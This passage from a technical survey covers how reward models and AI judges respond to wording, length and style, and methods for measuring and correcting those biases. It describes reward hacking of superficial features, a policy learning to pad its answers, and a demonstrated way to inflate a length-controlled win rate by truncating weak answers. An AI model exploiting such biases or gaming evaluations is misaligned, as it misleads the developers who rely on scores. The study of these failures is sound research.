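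To control for difficulty, the researchers then looked only at the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. At least one paraphrase led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 4.7% of these, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9%. Random variation between answers doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each item, they still found reliable errors on 4.0% of the theorems that DeepSeek V3 got right in the original wording, and on 35.4% of those that Claude Haiku 4.5 got right. The other models were too close together to rank, and those that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage.

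This measure is fairer, but it still depends on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of causing an error, a model will fail at least once on 26% of items with six paraphrases and on 46% with twelve. The same applies to flip rates for AI judges, so a figure for "any change" is hard to interpret without the number of rewrites.

### How the choice of paraphrases can fix a ranking

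Thomas and Thomas grouped their paraphrases into eight families, and no model was best on all eight. One family reverses comparisons, so that "$\sqrt{x} \ge 0$" becomes "$0 \le \sqrt{x}$". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of these paraphrases wrong, while GPT-4o got none wrong. Another family replaces a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors". GPT-4o got 10% of those wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 6% wrong.

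Suppose a test uses just these two families, and a share $w$ of its items reverse comparisons. Claude's error rate is $16.7w + 6(1-w)$ percent and GPT-4o's is $10(1-w)$ percent. The two are equal when $w$ is about 0.19, so Claude has the lower error rate if 10% of the items reverse comparisons, and GPT-4o has the lower rate if 30% do. The test's designer might choose either mix without intending to favor either model.

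The first version claimed that some weighting of the families could produce any ranking of the nine models. That doesn't follow from no model being best on everything, and the later version claims only that the choice of families determines the ranking. The most extreme reversals also involve families with only 24 and 26 items. It is safest to report each family separately and, if a single number is necessary, to weight the families by how often such rewordings occur in practice.

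A few bad paraphrases can also change how models rank. Thomas and Thomas looked for paraphrases that most models got wrong despite answering the original correctly, since the paraphrase was then probably at fault. They found four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models, because it had given the expected answers to the faulty versions. The method takes little work, but someone still has to read the paraphrases it flags, since a shared weakness could make most models fail a good one.

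## How can one attribute's effect be measured when a rewrite changes others too?

When a reward model scores a paraphrase lower than the original, any of several changed attributes may be the cause. To find out whether the model rewards length itself, the developer needs to know how the score would change if only the length changed.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat this as a causal question, like the effect of a drug on a patient. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute of interest and 0 if it doesn't. Every response then has two versions, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, which differ only in that attribute. The average treatment effect of the attribute on the reward for a prompt $X$ is

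$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the developer has to estimate the score of the other.

### Two estimates that mislead

The naive estimate ignores the missing versions. It takes the average score of the $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of the $n_0$ responses that lack it:

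$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i).$$

If the negative movie reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference in average reward between the two groups mixes the effect of sentiment with that of spelling. The difference can be large even if the reward doesn't depend on sentiment, and more data of the same kind won't separate the two effects.

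A better idea is to have a language model write the missing version. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust the attribute but "change *nothing* else". Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The single-rewrite estimate is the average of

$$\tilde{\delta} = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } W=0. \end{cases}$$

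But GPT-4o doesn't fully follow the instruction. It also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, and the single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of these off-target changes on the score as part of the attribute's effect.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, leaves the original's score out of the comparison. GPT-4o rewrites the response to reverse the attribute, then rewrites the result to restore it. The double-rewrite estimate is the average of

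$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0. \end{cases}$$

Both texts in each comparison have now passed through GPT-4o, so both should have clean spelling and formatting.

In one example, the attribute is whether a movie review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers had added typos to the original review.

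| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | yes | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, as if starting with a vowel lowered the reward by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$.

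Changes of meaning can also cancel out. In another review, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites imply a breakup that the original doesn't mention, so the breakup doesn't affect the comparison between them.

### When the errors cancel

The proof that RATE works rests on two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The second is that rewriting the text a second time leaves it about as polished as the first rewrite did.

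The other assumption is that the effects on the reward are additive. Let $\xi$ stand for the features that a rewrite may disturb, such as spelling, and $Z$ for those that it always leaves alone, such as the topic. The reward must then split into two parts:

$$R = A(W, Z) + B(\xi).$$

Fixing the typos must therefore add as much to the score of a positive review as to that of a negative one.

Take a response that has the attribute. Call its disturbed features $\xi_1$ after one rewrite and $\xi_2$ after two. The expected double-rewrite difference is

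$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(1,Z) + B(\xi_2) - A(0,Z) - B(\xi_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)\big],$$

because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ have the same distribution. What remains is the effect of the attribute alone. If the scores are also bounded and the responses are independent samples, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is right on average and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reber and colleagues present this only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work in some circumstances.

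The same algebra shows when a second rewrite is worthwhile. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses has the attribute. Let $b_1$ be the average score gain from off-target changes for these responses, and $b_0$ the average gain for the rest. The single-rewrite estimate is off by $(1-p)\,b_0 - p\,b_1$. If the data is evenly split and both groups gain equally from the off-target changes, the error is zero and one rewrite is enough. If only the responses with the attribute contain typos, the whole benefit of fixing them counts against the attribute.

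### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested this on movie reviews by adding typos only to those that started with a vowel. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero, as expected.

They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, treating its output as the reward. Length should hardly affect whether a review counts as positive. They varied the mix of about 9,000 reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate rose and fell with the correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate stayed constant. Most of the improvement came from the first rewrite, and the second added a smaller correction.

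In a third test, on ratings of chatbot answers, the researchers strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect grew, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. This test is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effect, only that it shouldn't depend on the mix of examples.

### Length bias in real reward models

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Developers built one of the models to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the correction achieved less than it seemed to and may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

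One of their examples shows how the effect of cleaner writing can be mistaken for the effect of length. A carelessly typed answer about the controls of shooter games scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, but shortening that rewrite lowered the score only to 0.147. Most of the gain evidently came from something other than length, probably the cleaner writing.

The correlations between length and score that Singhal and colleagues reported are naive measures in this sense, so some of the association may come from features that accompany length. Length can still cause problems in training, since their policy learned to write much longer answers. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behavior of a policy trained with that model.

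### Where the assumptions fail

In some of the examples that Reber and colleagues print, the method goes wrong. The scores below come from the reward model ArmoRM, and the last two columns give the attribute's estimated effect.

| Attribute | Topic of the response | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Five hit songs | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
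| Helpfulness | Treatments for anxiety | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| Length | Shaking your limbs after a stretch | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Sentiment | Uses of a criminal justice degree | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |

The original answer about songs listed five titles. To make it unhelpful, GPT-4o cut it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make it helpful again, GPT-4o added friendly words but no songs. It cut the answer about anxiety to "There are pills and talking", then asked the user for more details in the second rewrite. Both second rewrites failed to restore helpfulness, so the single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth.

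This may be common for helpfulness. In a random sample of eight responses, seven started out helpful. For those seven, the average effect of helpfulness is 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with double rewrites. Seven responses are far too few to be conclusive, but RATE's smaller estimates for helpfulness may partly reflect lost information rather than the removal of bias.

Rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its content. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it can delete facts that it can't recover when it lengthens the answer again, so comparing the two rewrites measures the value of padding instead of detail. Lengthening a short answer can add content that survives the second rewrite. The answer about stretching went from 71 words to 117 and then to 56, and the last version still had a sentence about muscle tension that the first rewrite had added.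 Length appears to raise the reward when measured with a single rewrite and lower it when measured with a double rewrite, but neither method isolates the effect of length.

In the sentiment example, GPT-4o changed what the degree "is able to" do to what it is "unable to" do, and then back again. This made the statement false when the sentiment was negative and true when it was positive. Because accuracy changed along with sentiment, rewriting twice can't cancel accuracy's effect, and both estimates may largely measure how much higher the reward model scores true statements. Reber and colleagues propose checking for off-target changes by comparing the scores of originals and twice-rewritten texts, but the error is hard to detect this way because the two scores are nearly identical.

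Additivity can fail as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful answer scores 5 without typos and 3 with them, while an unhelpful one scores 2 without typos and 1.5 with them. Helpfulness then adds 3 points in clean text but 1.5 in text with typos. If the originals contain typos and GPT-4o fixes them, RATE's estimate will be 3. That estimate may still be useful for training a language model, because the policy's own output will rarely contain typos.

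### Other ways to correct for imperfect edits

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guess about what a reward model prefers, such as a direct opening sentence, on two responses with different scores. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The guess passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. This partly guards against mistaking general polish for the feature's effect, since a rewriter that improves every text would make the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. But the test uses only the direction of each change, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

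The guesses often fail. For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's guesses passed in both directions, compared with 48% of those from a small model that He and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of earlier tests.

Another option is to subtract the effect of a placebo edit, which changes the text but is meant to leave the attribute alone. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that look up documents, rewrite them and answer a question from the result. To measure how much it matters that the rewritten text contains the answer, the researchers masked the answer, recorded the change in accuracy, and subtracted the change caused by masking another part of the text. A developer could test a reward model similarly, by subtracting the effect of a placebo rewrite. This avoids having to restore deleted information, but the placebo has to disturb the text about as much as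 the real edit does.

### Removing style by regression

Some leaderboards that rank language models handle a related problem by adjusting for style statistically, without changing the answers. The adjustment is meant to estimate how a model would rank if its answers weren't unusually long or heavily formatted.

AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

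$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how much length matters for model $m$, and $\psi$ lets difficulty affect models differently. The tanh function makes each additional difference in length count for less. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the model's predictions with the length term set to zero.

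Suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi_m$ is 1, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. If we ignore difficulty, that model wins $\sigma(\tanh 1)$, or about 68%, of the comparisons, compared with 50% when the length term is removed.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling models to be concise or detailed.

| Model | Measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
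|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The adjustment worked well for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by giving detailed answers instead of concise ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that another model's controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because a longer answer can be better.

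Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is moderate (p = 0.07), and length also affects human voters.

The regression treats whatever varies with length as an effect of length, and Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for strong ones about as long as the baseline's. Every bad answer was then short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

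Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and fits a Bradley-Terry model to their votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the fit: the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. If $X$ records which models competed and $Z$ holds these differences, the probability that the left-hand model wins is

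$$\sigma(X^\top\beta + Z^\top\gamma),$$

where $\beta$ contains the models' adjusted strengths and $\gamma$ the effects of style. They divide each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens matter much more beside a 20-token answer than beside a 500-token one.

Length was by far the most important of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. All models share the same $\gamma$, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate $\phi_m$ for each, so a single developer should find it harder to manipulate the adjustment.

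Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute some of the improvement to style. Regression also adjusts only for the features on its list. RATE doesn't need a list of confounding features, but the errors in its rewrites must cancel, a requirement regression avoids because it uses no rewrites.

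### Arena's practice in 2026

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, still uses regression to control for style, and publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings with and without that control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style were fairly stable over time in data from April to July 2025.

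According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the site made the ranking without style adjustment the default for search while it studied the difference.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two more biases in those votes. Users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. Adjusting for an answer's position is safer than adjusting for its length, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

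## How is a reward model trained to ignore wording?

Developers have tried to stop a reward model's scores from depending on wording by adding rewritten texts to the training data, adding a penalty to the loss, or changing how the model turns its internal representation of a text into a score. Most of these methods make scores steadier on some test. It is harder to show that the model stays accurate, and that the improvement comes from the invariance requirement rather than from the extra training data that usually accompanies it.

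### Paraphrases as data and as a penalty

Wu and colleagues compared the two simplest methods. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations with rated responses, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response. Paraphrasing the prompts worked less well in early trials. Their reward model learns to predict the rating $s$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

In data augmentation, the paraphrase $\tilde y$ becomes another training example with the same rating:

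$$L_{\text{aug}} = (R(x,y)-s)^2 + (R(x,\tilde y)-s)^2.$$

The other method, regularization, compares the paraphrase's score with the original's score instead of with the rating:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = (R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y))^2.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the gap between the two scores adds to the loss, and Wu and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 10$. Suppose the rating is 0.8 and the model scores the original 0.9 and the paraphrase 0.6. The error on the original contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the gap contributes $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$, so the loss is 0.91. Under augmentation, the same scores give a loss of 0.05.

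| Scores of original and paraphrase | Loss with augmentation | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Both losses are lowest when both scores are correct, but a real model can't reach zero loss on every example. When it can't, augmentation favors the first row, where the scores are nearer the rating, while the penalty favors the second, where the scores agree with each other but are both too low.

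The methods are more alike than they look. If $m$ is the average of the two scores and $g$ is the gap between them, the augmentation loss equals

$$L_{\text{aug}} = 2(m-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2.$$

So augmentation already penalizes the gap, with a weight of one half. Regularization with $\alpha = 10$ makes that weight 20 times larger and no longer compares the paraphrase with the rating.

A high penalty weight increases the loss on correct scores when the paraphrase is unfaithful. Suppose the paraphraser drops a fact, so the original deserves 0.8 and the paraphrase 0.5. A reward model that gives these scores has a loss of 0.09 under augmentation and 0.9 under the penalty. The formula equalizes the scores of any versions it is given, including prompts that mention different demographic groups, so the developer has to decide beforehand which versions deserve equal scores. PRISM, the method of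 Ye, Zheng and Zhang, derives its invariance from groups of transformations instead of individual paraphrases.

### Steadier scores and lower accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on the original RewardBench pairs and on the transformed ones in reWordBench. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for training with the penalty. The last two columns are in percentage points.

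| Part of the test | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after transformation | Drop, all transformations | Drop, paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

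The penalized model's drop in accuracy on Chat was roughly half as large, but 3.1 of the 7.4 points of improvement came from its lower accuracy on the originals. Lower accuracy on the originals also accounted for more than half of the improvement on Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, and all of it on Safety, where the penalized model was less accurate both before and after the transformations. Augmentation gave intermediate results, cutting the drop on Chat to 12.2 points while lowering accuracy on the originals by only 0.6 points.

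Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed pairs is a better measure of quality, because models can overfit to RewardBench. That concern is reasonable for the models at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, but less convincing in this experiment, where all the models were trained on the same separate dataset. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from cues that happen to work on RewardBench, such as its math answer formats, but some may be a real loss of quality.

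Training on paraphrases also helped with other transformations. On Chat, the drop under transformations other than paraphrase shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points. A higher penalty weight also made the model less affected when the better response appeared before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. These changes don't resemble paraphrases, so the model must have learned something more general than how Llama rewords a sentence.

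Oddly, robustness to paraphrase itself barely changed on Chat Hard and got slightly worse on Reasoning. The Chat Hard result may be due to paraphrases that drifted in meaning. If a paraphrase removes the subtle difference that made one response better, training cannot restore the correct ranking, and Chat Hard has more pairs that differ subtly. The Reasoning figure is hard to interpret because that part of the test consists of code and arithmetic, which the paper elsewhere excludes from paraphrasing.

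Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and to fine-tune a language model on responses chosen this way. Llama-3-70B judged which responses were better. Responses obtained with the penalized reward model won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained with the ordinary one, and 60–80% with the starting model's own. Among pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens, the win rates against the ordinary reward model were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% for fine-tuning.

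The benefit is modest. Each length-matched figure comes from 100–250 comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from chance. Llama-3-70B was the judge and also wrote the training paraphrases, so if the reward model learned some of Llama's stylistic preferences, the judgments would be biased in the reward model's favor.

### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

A paraphrase penalty teaches a reward model only what to ignore. In Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed, the model also practices responding to differences that matter. The training data comes from four steps:

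1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a weak answer to improve one of these attributes, or a strong answer to make one worse, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers take two answers, either original or rewritten, and attach them to an unrelated question. This pair gets the label "tie".
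4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

The third step, which is unusual, pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. For example, two answers about why leaves change color are both useless as answers to "How do I reset my router?", even if one is longer and full of bold type. If a reward model still scores the longer one higher, the reason can't be that it explains leaves better, so the tie label discourages the model from rewarding the length and the bold type. No one has to list these features in advance or ask a rewriter to vary them.

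The preferred pairs use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For the ties, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. The loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is the average of the losses for the two possible preferences. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A difference of one point raises it to 0.81 and a difference of two points to 1.13.

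However, training a reward model to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question may not remove its bias toward length. The model could learn to recognize irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, while still favoring long answers that address the question. Whether this happens needs to be tested experimentally.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs with mismatched prompts and answers. In the table, "separate scores" means Bradley-Terry models, and "direct comparison" means models that read both answers and choose one. The original reWordBench data was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it, and their results aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

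| Type of model | Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Separate scores | reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Direct comparison | RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Direct comparison | reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome raised accuracy on the original pairs as well as on the transformed ones. Accuracy fell only on held-out UltraFeedback data, by about half a point. For models that score each response separately, most of the gain was in general accuracy rather than robustness, since the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs shrank only from 17.7 to 15.7 points. For models that compare two responses directly, the drop shrank more, from 21.3 to 15.1 points.

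Much of the gain also depends on the model used to write the pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2 for reward models that compare answers directly. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. That seems right, but the smaller lead suggests that a good part of the original gain came from that knowledge. The gain on safety questions, from 69% to 84% for reward models that score answers separately, may also come partly from what Gemini had already learned about what makes an answer harmful.

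To see whether the ties matter, Srivastava and colleagues trained one version without them and others with different kinds of tie. Every version with ties beat the one without, but ties between an answer and its paraphrase helped less than other kinds. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method was to rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing can accidentally change quality, and that the variation it produces doesn't resemble the variation in real responses.

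They also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in what the model learns grows very slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one attribute, but Reber and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o suggest that language models rarely make such edits.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases with four candidates and 45% with 32. The ordinary model's wins also rose, from 14% to 22%, as ties became rarer. Crome won about two thirds of the decided cases throughout, so its relative advantage did not grow with $n$.

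On a test of harmful requests, 39.4% of the answers Crome selected were harmful when it chose among 32 candidates, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. With two candidates, the figures were 32.2% and 32.8%. Choosing among more candidates therefore made the outputs less safe under both reward models, though the increase in harmful answers was smaller under Crome.

### Training against a bias after finding it

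Crome avoids naming the features a reward model should ignore, whereas He and colleagues look for specific biases to correct. They used RewardExplainer, their system for guessing and testing what a reward model prefers, on 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They identified six suspicious preferences: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, mentioning adjacent topics, sounding decisive, and attaching precise figures to uncertainty.

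GPT-4o then added one of these features to the rejected response in existing preference pairs, leaving the preferred response unchanged. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" might become "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The researchers removed pairs in which the preferred response was no longer clearly better, then fine-tuned three reward models on the remaining pairs with the ordinary loss.

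He and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of each reward model on an equal amount of general preference data, a control that many such studies lack. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
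| FsfairX | General data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | General data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | General data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-V2 | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

In the control, general data alone produced 6.0 of RM-Mistral's 8.5-point gain on RewardHackBench, so most of that gain cannot be attributed to removing biases. General data accounted for at least half of the gain on this test for all three models. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data produced most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork-V2, the newest model and initially the strongest, hardly benefited on either test.

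The added feature always appears in the losing response, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the feature instead of learning to ignore it. Penalizing padding may be harmless, but a model that learned to penalize precise statements of uncertainty would underrate a good weather forecast. Adding the feature to the preferred response equally often would remove this incentive, as would including pairs labeled as ties, like Crome's.

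### Separating features inside the model

Other methods change the inside of the reward model instead of the texts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CausalRM. A reward model normally computes a vector $h$ that represents the prompt and response, and turns it into a score. CausalRM first splits $h$ into two smaller vectors. One, $z^c$, is supposed to hold what matters for quality, and the other, $z^n$, everything else. Only $z^c$ contributes to the score.

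The training objective has several parts:

$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 K_n - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, computed from $z^c$. The terms $K_c$ and $K_n$ limit how much information each vector can carry. $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$ from the two vectors together, which keeps the model from discarding information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a small additional network, the adversary, which is trained to predict people's preferences from $z^n$. The adversary is trained to minimize this loss, while the rest of the model is trained to maximize it, so that $z^n$ ends up with nothing that helps predict preferences.

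The objective has a weakness in principle, because nothing in it distinguishes an attribute that people value from one that merely accompanies what they value. Length is a spurious attribute, but it predicts preferences in the training data, as accuracy does. The adversary therefore removes both from $z^n$, and the preference loss favors keeping both in $z^c$. Only the limit on the information in $z^c$ works against keeping length, and it works against keeping useful attributes too.

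The results are nevertheless good. In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test pairs, each response had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting the vector, and 1.7 for CausalRM. The limit alone therefore seems to provide most of the protection, which fits the objection above, though the split appears to add some.

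CausalRM's average score also hardly varied with the length of correct math solutions, whereas the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. In reinforcement learning on math problems, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. On problems from other sources, the figures were 89.6%, 83.1% and 88.5%. In both cases, CausalRM's gain was more than 6 percentage points over the ordinary reward model but at most 1.5 over the best alternative.

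A cheaper approach requires no training of the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* looks for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five attributes. These are the four it counts in the text, such as length and exclamation marks, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. When the reward model scores a new response, the method fixes these neurons at their median activity $m^*$. The comparison between two responses becomes

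$$R(x_1, m^*) - R(x_2, m^*),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two responses together with their prompt. The neurons, less than 2% of the total and mostly in the early layers, can then no longer contribute to the difference.

The intervention has a small measured effect on the scorers. The table compares it on RM-Bench with a much simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one.

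| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Intervention | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

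The intervention avoids the length penalty's losses on the easy comparisons only because it changes so little. A neuron that tracks length may also track the amount of detail, so fixing it could remove useful information along with the bias.

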